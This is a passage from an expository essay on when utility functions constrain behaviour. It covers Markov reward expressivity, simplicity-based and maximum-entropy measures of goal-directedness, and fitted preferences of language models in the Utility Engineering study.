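The post does this with a cycle like the fruit trader's, in which an agent trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If the agent would choose at random between equally good options, its fixed choices show that it strictly prefers each food to the one it trades away, and no assignment of values can fit all three preferences. If it may break ties in any way, the three foods must have the same value, although other outcomes can still be better or worse.

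### What a snapshot leaves out

A utility function over final states depends only on how things stand at the end. Suppose a traveler promises to visit a friend on the way from B to X. Whether or not the traveler makes the visit, the trip ends at X with the same amount of money. A function of final place and money assigns both trips the same utility, so it can't represent a preference for keeping the promise. Utility over final states also can't represent a preference for avoiding harm along the way if the harm leaves no trace at the end. If a delivery robot knocks someone down and the person has recovered by the time the robot arrives, the delivery gets the same utility as one in which no one was hurt.

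The friend will remember the missed visit, so the final state differs if it includes memories. But including memories and other traces weakens the restriction. Suppose the B and C agent gets a receipt showing where it started. "X with a receipt from B" and "X with a receipt from C" are then different final states, and a utility function can rank them differently. The agent's two payments therefore fit a utility function over final states, even if the agent likes money.

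In the extreme case, only one path from a given start leads to each final state, so any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends. Since most events leave some trace, a fully detailed description of the world at a later time might contain most of the history we meant to exclude.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post makes the related objection that we can treat almost any system as optimizing something far away if we describe its distant effects suitably. The reply is that the theorem requires only a notion of distance in space and time. That is true, but an observer applying the theorem must still decide which distant states count as the same. Restricting utility to later outcomes therefore has the most content when we also specify which features of those outcomes count, such as place and money.

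### Several snapshots

Suppose the traveler has promised to be at a friend's house at noon and also wants to be home by night. A utility function over two snapshots, one at noon and one at night, can express both aims, but it still excludes some behavior. If two histories have the same noon snapshot and the same current state in the afternoon, the traveler has the same options with the same utilities in both. A traveler who maximizes this function can then choose differently in the two cases only if the best options are tied, even if the morning routes were different.

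The toy theorem applies between noon and night, with the noon snapshot held fixed. Each additional snapshot shortens the periods over which choices have to be consistent with each other. With a snapshot at every step, utility can depend on the whole history of states.

Someone may also care about both a later outcome and how they bring it about. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a reader describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act with honor at all times. Suppose Bob's utility is his final savings in dollars minus a fixed penalty for each lie he tells. If he tells one lie for $500 but refuses to tell another for $800, no fixed penalty fits both choices, though any choices would fit if each lie could have its own penalty.

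### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning usually takes utility to be a sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, which may include the state and the action. When the umbrella walker's utility was a sum of Markov rewards, only four of the 1,024 policies were possible.

Whether rewards can depend on actions also matters here. Suppose an agent can move freely between the rooms of a house. If rewards depend only on the room, staying put in every room is optimal only if all the rooms have equal rewards. If rewards can also depend on the action, we can reward staying. The earlier result from Skalse and colleagues implies that rewards of this kind can make any non-random policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. For non-random policies, such rewards can fail to fit only if the policy depends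 on the past or if we ask for more than one optimal policy.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might want a reward to express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, the paper proves that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies are always going left, right, up or down, but no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others.

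A simpler case shows why. A driver travels along First Street and then Second Street, and may drive on either side but must use the same side on both. Let a and b be the rewards for driving on the left and right of First Street, and c and d the rewards for driving on the left and right of Second Street.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left on both | a + c |
| Right on both | b + d |
| Left, then right | a + d |
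| Right, then left | b + c |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. A function of the whole trip can express the task by giving 1 to trips that keep to one side and 0 to the others.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they found inexpressible sets in nearly every condition they tried. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to be expressible. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

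### The extra axiom

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee a Markov reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the axioms to preferences over lotteries of histories, which yields a utility function over histories. We can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes in the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on everything that has already happened.

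To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. For any two possible futures, A and B, and any step t that might come before either, the difference in utility between "t, then A" and "t, then B" must equal the difference between A and B multiplied by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. This number can depend on t but not on A or B. The two-street driver violates the axiom by preferring to stay on whichever side, left or right, they have just driven on. Multiplying a fixed difference by a number that is never negative can't reverse its sign, so it can't produce both preferences.

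Using the same discount for every step is stricter still. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 and a high path worth 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He gives reasonable-looking utilities for the possible walks that no state-based reward with a fixed discount can represent.

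Some goals can't be expressed as maximizing expected utility, even with a utility function over whole histories. Suppose a delivery service wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of breakages is at most 1. Plan A makes one delivery with no breakages, and plan B makes five deliveries with two breakages. The service prefers A, because B exceeds the limit. If a fair coin toss could cancel either plan, leaving no deliveries and no breakages, A would have 0.5 expected deliveries, and B would have 2.5 expected deliveries and one expected breakage. The service would then prefer B, because it would be within the limit. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can violate independence.

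### Balance, risk and ways back

Markov rewards can't express several tasks that people commonly care about. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since a learning program may never find the best one. They prove that when a task combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can produce the right ranking only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the originals.

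Suppose an agent collects one unit of food or water at each step and wants to make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible. It should collect whichever it has less of. If the current state doesn't record what it has collected, no Markov reward can express this goal.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. An economist would replace the total with a function that rises more slowly at higher totals, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can reproduce such a function on every conceivable trajectory. Any new reward that keeps all trajectories in the same order can change only the scale and zero point of the total. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where a reward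 can depend on the path because only one path leads to each state.

The third kind of task concerns what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to avoid places with no way back, but doesn't require it to return. If we know an environment's layout, we can list those places and penalize entering them. But no single reward function works in every environment, because a room with a way back in one building may have none in another.

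### Adding a little memory

Many of these problems disappear if the agent remembers a few relevant facts. The traveler needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the promised visit has happened, and the two-street driver needs to remember only which side they used first. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others handles tasks like the driver's by adding such information to the state.

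A reward machine does this systematically. It has a finite number of memory states, which change when specified events happen, and the reward depends on those changes. *RM-VLM* (2026), a paper on building such machines from written instructions, explains that a reward that depends on the past becomes Markov once the state includes both the world's state and the machine's. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a miner that finds platinum or gold but gets paid only on reaching the market. The machine's memory state records which metal the miner found.

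A machine with two memory states can't track every detail of a long history, so it still restricts behavior. With enough memory states, though, it could record every history of a finite run and reward whatever a given policy does. An observer therefore has to fix the events and the number of memory states before seeing the behavior, or at least penalize adding more.

Ways of specifying goals can't all be ranked on a single scale from restrictive to permissive. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. Reward machines and long-run average rewards, for example, can each express some tasks that the other can't. Arbitrary functions of whole trajectories are very expressive but generally too hard to optimize in practice.

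### Coherence over resources

Alex Turner, who studies why many different goals favor keeping options open, has suggested looking for coherence in how agents use resources. We could then criticize an agent for wasting fuel or time without knowing what final outcome it wants.

Suppose an agent runs two errands. On the first, it burns an extra liter of fuel to save 5 minutes. On the second, it declines to burn an extra liter to save 20 minutes. If it had used the extra liter on the second errand instead, it would have spent the same amount of fuel and saved 15 more minutes. It has wasted time, whatever it wants fuel and time for. The B and C agent wastes cents in the same way.

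Turner draws on Wentworth's idea that only a few of the many things an agent can affect now will matter much later. The two errands may involve different streets, packages and people, but the first affects the second mainly through the fuel and time that remain. Wentworth would like to define resources as whatever connects loosely related situations in this way, rather than start with a list of them. The rates at which an agent exchanges these resources would then show how it trades control in one situation for control in another. Turner thinks this approach is on the right track.

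This is only a proposal for a theorem. What counts as a resource also depends on the circumstances, since money is useless to someone alone in another star system. And the agent may have had a reason to drive slowly on the second errand, such as a box of eggs in the back. If driving faster would have broken the eggs, their loss belongs in the comparison, and the agent may not have wasted anything. If the agent simply prefers driving slowly on that road, a defender can add that preference to its utility function, and the apparent waste no longer counts against maximization.

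## Simplicity and measures of goal-directedness

An observer can explain away apparent waste by adding preferences to a utility function, such as a liking for driving slowly on one road, but each addition makes the function longer. Some researchers therefore restrict the length of utility functions as well as what the functions can depend on. On this view, saying that a system maximizes U is informative only if it describes the system's behavior more briefly, or predicts it better, than a plain account would.

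### Two programs for a twitching robot

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez imagines sending someone a program that predicts the behavior of a robot that only twitches. One program prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of everything the robot could do, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is 1 for the actual consequences of the twitching and 0 for any others. The second program is much longer but makes the same predictions.

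We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. Fernandez proposes that a system's behavior is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the behavior treats the system as an expected utility maximizer. By his looser test, behavior seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat the system as a maximizer.

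Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whose post Fernandez was answering, replied that Fernandez's definition explains much of what people mean by a goal but "proves too much" as an argument about danger. Many of his relatives, he said, have no better way to model a laptop than as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that the definition is also supposed to cover mice, which aren't dangerous either. In his view, a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimizer. Shah's example counts against the looser test, which depends on what the observer knows. It counts less against the shortest-program test, because an engineer's description of the laptop is available whether or not Shah's relatives have read it.

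Another commenter doubted that the definition would be useful. To check whether a proposed AI system is best modeled as a maximizer, we would have to work out its behavior and compare it with that of various maximizers. But once we knew its behavior, we could see directly whether it would deceive us.

In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a reason to care about goals even when another description fits the behavior equally well. Two programs play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Describing the first program as "trying to win" predicts its moves in the new game, which a list of its old moves can't do. Shah adds that "the particular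 policy it follows" shouldn't count as a goal, but that he doesn't know how to exclude it in theory.

### Charging for computation

Length alone does not exclude the indicator function. Let D be the length of the shortest program that computes a policy. Let G be the length of the shortest utility function and set of beliefs that make the policy the only optimum. A general-purpose optimizer of fixed length a can compute the policy from the utility function and beliefs, so D ≤ G + a. A wrapper of fixed length b can turn any program for the policy into an indicator function, so G ≤ D + b. Therefore D and G never differ by more than a constant, however purposeful or aimless the behavior is.

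Fernandez points out that the choice of programming language changes such comparisons by at most an additive constant. This doesn't matter when the lengths differ by a lot, but here D and G differ by no more than a constant. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the first half of this point. If computing time is ignored, a mechanical description can include an interpreter for agents, so it need not exceed the goal-based description by more than the interpreter's length.

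However, the optimizer may be too slow to be practical. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but choosing even the first move would take far too long. To play well in a reasonable time, a program needs something more, such as the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Orseau and colleagues note that this network plays at a high level even without search. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated briefly.

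A formal definition can use this difference. Let C be a cost that combines a program's length with charges for the time and memory it uses. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs B such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and B, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + C(B) + g.

C(B), the term for the beliefs, increases with their distance from a default set of beliefs that favors simple worlds. Suppose the rules of chess, the aim of winning and some ordinary beliefs about opponents total 10,000 units, and the lowest total for a program that wins as often as a certain player is a million. The player then has a g of at least 990,000.

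The trivial constructions now score about zero or less:

- An indicator function costs about as much as the policy it copies. Since π does as well as itself, the inequality must hold for π′ = π, which leaves almost nothing for g.
- Under a constant utility function, every policy does as well as π, including the cheapest one there is.
- If we say that the robot believes any other action would burn down the building, the belief has to specify which actions are safe, so it costs about as much as the policy.

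The twitching robot can't score highly under any U, because g never exceeds the complexity of the robot's policy, which is tiny.

To apply the definition, someone has to choose how heavily to weight time and memory. Finding the program that plays chess as well as a given player with the smallest weighted total of the two may be impossible in practice. It is also an open question whether a high g determines the agent's goal.

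### Betting on agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions by how well they predict a system's behavior, not by their length. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. An observer gives each type a probability of one half, divides that probability among many specific descriptions of the type, and updates by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

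In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If it is a device, it follows a rule that determines each move from what is in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules.

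Suppose the triangle is already moving toward the red balloon and takes ten more steps in a straight line, with an empty square ahead of it each time. Each step is the single best move for reaching the red balloon and a mistake for reaching any other balloon. The path has a probability of 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.023, under the agent descriptions and 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or about 0.0035, under the device descriptions. The observer should therefore be about 87 percent confident that the triangle is an agent.

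A triangle that can only go straight ahead would have produced the same path. The triangle looks like an agent here because the device descriptions assign every reaction the same prior probability. If we gave "keep going" the same prior probability as the red balloon, one in four, the odds between agent and device would be about even. So whether the triangle looks like an agent depends on which descriptions the observer considers simple before seeing any behavior.

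Penalizing descriptions for computing time raises a related problem. The observer can do the planning for an agent description, so the penalty covers only the goal, while the penalty for a device description covers every computation. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate.

### Goals and planners

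These proposals assume that an agent pursues its goal well, or at least errs at random. Without that assumption, simplicity is not enough to determine what the agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a poker hand in which the same call could serve opposite goals. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

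In their model, a planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy. For any policy π, at least three absurd pairs are compatible:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
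| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest compatible pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But π can be computed from any compatible pair, so no pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a short wrapper, so all three are within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

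A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. If someone has reward function R and planner p, their policy can also be produced by the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the planner's description, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues their goals imperfectly from one who wants the opposite and nearly always fails.

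These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which wrappers and reversals are short. Someone could design a language in which the description of the true pair is the single symbol 0 and that of every other pair is extremely long, but they would have to know the true pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of each such bias. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about even in the Allais choices. The argument is plausible, but the conclusion about signs doesn't depend on it.

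Some obvious fixes also fail. Penalizing only the reward function's complexity favors the pair with zero reward, and penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the two pairs with simple planners. Penalizing running time doesn't exclude the pair with zero reward, because its planner runs as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

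The result therefore shows that we can't reliably infer what a person wants by finding the shortest combination of goal and planner. It is a much weaker objection to proposals that fix the planner in advance. Fernandez's second program, for example, always maximizes, which excludes planners that ignore or minimize their reward. It doesn't exclude the indicator function, but the formal definition that accounts for computing resources gives that function a g of about zero.

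But if we hold the planner fixed by assuming that a biased person plans well, we will mistake their errors for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. We might learn more from Alice's thought process than from her call, if we could see whether she was estimating the cards or reading Bob. But we would first have to know what the parts of that process represent.

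### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) fix a range of planners, from perfect to random, and ask how well any of them predicts an agent. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

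Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor smells cheese, which is equally likely to be at the left or the right end. The mouse goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The measure has three steps.

The first step finds the least committed policy, meaning the one with the highest entropy, at each level of expected utility. One policy with an expected utility of 0.9 goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time, whichever side it is on. Another with the same expected utility always gets cheese on the left and gets it 80 percent of the time on the right. The first is less committed because its average entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the second. Choosing it requires no assumption about the mouse beyond its expected utility. In this example, the least committed policies are those that go toward the cheese with the same probability,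 p, on both sides.

The second step finds which of these policies best predicts the mouse. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The third step subtracts the score of a predictor that treats every option as equally likely, which is ln(1/2), or −0.69.

| p | Average log probability | After subtracting chance |
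|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | −0.47 | 0.22 |

The best value is p = 0.9, so the mouse's MEG is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.53 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that gets it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that moves at random scores zero.

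A constant utility function also scores zero. Every policy has the same expected utility under it, so the least committed policy with that expected utility chooses actions uniformly at random. The same holds for any utility function whose value the agent can't affect. MEG therefore doesn't need a separate rule to exclude constant functions.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the least committed policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the value of the action, including the value of what is likely to follow and a bonus for keeping later choices random. β sets how strongly the policy favors actions with higher Q. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. For the 90 percent mouse, β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The prediction score has a single peak, so a computer can find the best β by adjusting it in small steps.

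If β were always 1, the score would depend on the units of utility. With 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the behavior of a mouse that never misses would have an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling both numbers would raise this to −0.018, although the two functions represent the same preferences. MEG avoids the problem because doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

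β can also be negative, so a mouse that flees the cheese 90 percent of the time scores 0.37 too. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such a consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. Without that sign, MEG shows how strongly the cheese matters to the mouse's behavior but leaves open whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

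### When utility can copy the policy

If nobody knows what the agent might want, MEG takes the highest score across a chosen class of utility functions, so the result depends on the class. Suppose another mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is, and so gets it half the time. If utility can depend only on getting the cheese, the best prediction is a coin toss and the mouse scores zero. If utility can depend on the mouse's own actions, we can assign 1 to going left and 0 to going right, and the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69.

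The general case uses the lemma about entropy bonuses from earlier. If the class includes every function of histories and actions, it includes the one that adds up the logarithms of the probabilities with which the policy acts. (An action with zero probability needs a very large penalty instead.) With β = 1, the least committed policy for that function is the agent's own policy, and nothing can predict the agent better. With n equally available options at each step, the MEG per step is then

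ln n − the average entropy of the policy.

This formula contains nothing about outcomes, so it measures only how predictable the agent is. The twitching robot has three options and no randomness. It therefore scores ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, every second, which is the maximum for an agent with three options. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that all deterministic policies are maximally goal-directed toward their own actions if the class is expressive enough. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would therefore tell us little.

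In related work, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by a goal and by beliefs about its surroundings. They prove that every system has at least one such description, which may be trivial, and that a description can single out a system if and only if the system is deterministic. They treat it as a strength that a system can have more than one description, because on Dennett's view the observer chooses how to interpret a system.

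MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by letting utility depend only on variables other than actions, such as the state of the world. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions works only if they can't be inferred from the remaining variables. If utility may depend on where the mouse ends up, the mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 again, because its final position shows which way it went.

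They also prove that if an agent can affect a later variable only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier variable is at least as high as its score for the later one. This is because any utility function over the later variable can be turned into one over the earlier variable that favors the same policies, by giving each earlier value the average utility that follows from it. An agent with a goal for next week should therefore already show goal-directedness toward tomorrow's outcomes, so we don't have to wait a week for evidence. But the score can't distinguish something the agent wants as an end from something it wants only as a means.

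### Measuring agents on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. At each step there is a 30 percent chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square.

They computed one score using this reward and another by searching for the utility function over states that best predicted the agent. In the search, they represented the function with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units.

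The first experiment used agents that take the best action most of the time and act at random with probability ε. These are some of the results:

| ε | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

As expected, both scores fall toward zero as the agent becomes more random. But at ε = 0.1, the function found by the search scores more than ten times as high as the reward for which the agent's usual actions are optimal. This may be because of how these agents make mistakes. A least committed policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents are as likely to step toward the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A flexible utility function could partly compensate for this mismatch. A high score for a function found by searching is therefore weak evidence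 that the agent was built to pursue it.

In the second experiment, the agents were optimal, and the goal was 1 to 4 squares long in each direction from the corner.

| Length of goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed at it. The trend isn't perfect, since the score for the true reward rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because an agent with a large goal area heads for the nearest part of it, and a function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the function found by the search scored lower than the true reward. The search can get stuck before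 reaching the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the class's score.

These numbers are larger than the mouse's because the agents made many decisions, each of which can add to the total, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The measure also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of the agent's past behavior isn't enough. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the grid.

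### Objections

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with cases in which a goal makes no difference to what an agent should do. For a mouse that wants cheese, all paths through a grid are equally good if the grid has no cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse wherever it goes.

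They say that an agent then counts as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence, but MEG gives a score of zero there. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it matters only if we judge the score relative to the highest possible one. If the score measures the amount of evidence, zero is right, because nothing the mouse does could show whether it wants cheese. A mouse may still want something it can't get, and MEG would miss this.

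A method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) addresses a related difficulty, which is that an agent can have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it first estimates the agent's capabilities, then compares its behavior with the best those capabilities allow. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the results show that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance.

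A more serious objection is that goals described more or less finely can fit the same behavior. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. If all the cheese in the grid is yellow and nothing else is, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" predict the same movements and receive the same score. Adding a yellow block of wood could separate these two, but other descriptions would still fit, such as wanting cheese only when hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a measurement describes how well someone's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone.

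MEG treats the rest of the world as fixed, which is a problem when two mice react to each other, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where we can use MEG, though it doesn't show that the measure is wrong for a single mouse.

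Looking inside the agent might avoid some of these problems. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera try this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), partly because Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small grids. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different internal states can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. The weights must still have contained the information in some form, since they determine how the network behaves, but it was hard for those classifiers to read.

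Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when several agents together count as one, and their answer also depends on a chosen utility function. They define an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally, by some standard, to a given utility function. They note that if we allow any utility function, every mechanism is an agent, and that a constant function avoids false predictions only by yielding no substantive predictions.

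They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in the mechanisms around it would change its behavior. This excludes the robot that twitches whatever happens. But a robot that reacted arbitrarily to its surroundings would still pass with a constant utility function, since every reaction is optimal under it. The condition is an adequate test only when someone has also specified a utility function that could fail to fit the behavior.

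Defenders of these measures can accept that the measures depend on such choices. Rajcic and Søgaard have no great objection to researchers who grant that goal-directedness is elusive in theory but find the measures useful in practice, provided that those researchers state their assumptions and use the methods where the assumptions are appropriate. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

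The best version of this reply is that a score can depend on a choice of variables without being arbitrary. Once we specify the environment, the mouse's decisions and a utility function that depends only on getting cheese, everyone who does the calculation gets 0.37 for the first mouse and zero for the one that always goes left. Neither result was guaranteed. The yellow block would then test whether the first mouse's score reflects an interest in cheese or in yellow things. If the mouse ignores the block and keeps going to the cheese, then of the two goals, only "get cheese" predicts its behavior in the new grid.

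## Preferences and tradeoff weights measured in language models

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. We can ask it thousands of direct questions about its preferences, whereas we have to infer what a mouse wants from where it goes. In several experiments, a single utility function has fitted the model's answers well, which is informative because the fit could have failed. But a system can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

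### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". Answers can vary from one run to the next, so they asked about each pair 20 times, ten with the descriptions in each order.

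They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a random utility. For every comparison, this statistical model draws a utility for each option from a bell curve and picks the higher one. If an outcome's curve has average μ and variance σ², the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

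Suppose x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5. Then x beats y with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent, so it should win about 17 of the 20 comparisons. If y beats z by the same margin, and z also has a variance of 0.5, x should beat z about 98 percent of the time. The statistical model therefore restricts both the direction and the strength of the preferences.

### How the fit could have failed

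The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. In the later conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report fitting 1,000 parameters, an average and a variance for each outcome, to answers about 8,965 pairs. That is about nine pairs per parameter.

The variances affect how often the more likely option is chosen, but which option is more likely depends only on the order of the 500 averages. There are about 10¹¹³⁴ possible orders and about 10²⁶⁹⁹ possible patterns of 8,965 choices between two options, so fewer than one pattern in 10¹⁵⁶⁴ matches any order perfectly.

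An imperfect fit can still be informative, because we can check whether the fitted utilities predict answers to other pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they predicted the more frequent answer 92.0 percent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the language model with coin tosses, accuracy fell to 50.3 percent. Across models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76. Cycles also became rarer. Coin tosses put three outcomes in a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

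The claim that these models' answers roughly follow one ranking therefore has content, and the evidence supports it. The evidence is weaker for choices between options ranked close together, because Mazeika and colleagues chose the test pairs at random, and many random pairs are easy to decide.

These utilities are also assigned to whole outcomes, unlike tradeoff weights, which apply to features that outcomes share. The driver's weights on speed and scenery implied a preference between any two new routes. Here, the statistical model gives "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000" each their own parameters and doesn't require the larger sum to rank higher. The fitted utilities predict untested choices among the 500 outcomes, but not choices involving a new outcome.

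Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models for something more general than a separate utility for each outcome. As a neural network processes text, it computes internal values called activations. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the activations its description produced. In small models the probes did little better than chance, but in larger ones they were nearly as accurate as the separate utilities.

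A probe applies the same weights to every outcome, so it also makes predictions about new ones. But with thousands of weights and only 500 outcomes, a probe is most informative when it predicts utilities for outcomes left out of its training data. Even then, it shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it to choose.

### Lotteries and means

The fitted averages give the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. These sizes are based on how consistently a model prefers one outcome to another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured gaps with gambles. The two methods could give different results, so comparing them tests whether the fitted averages also describe how the model chooses between gambles.

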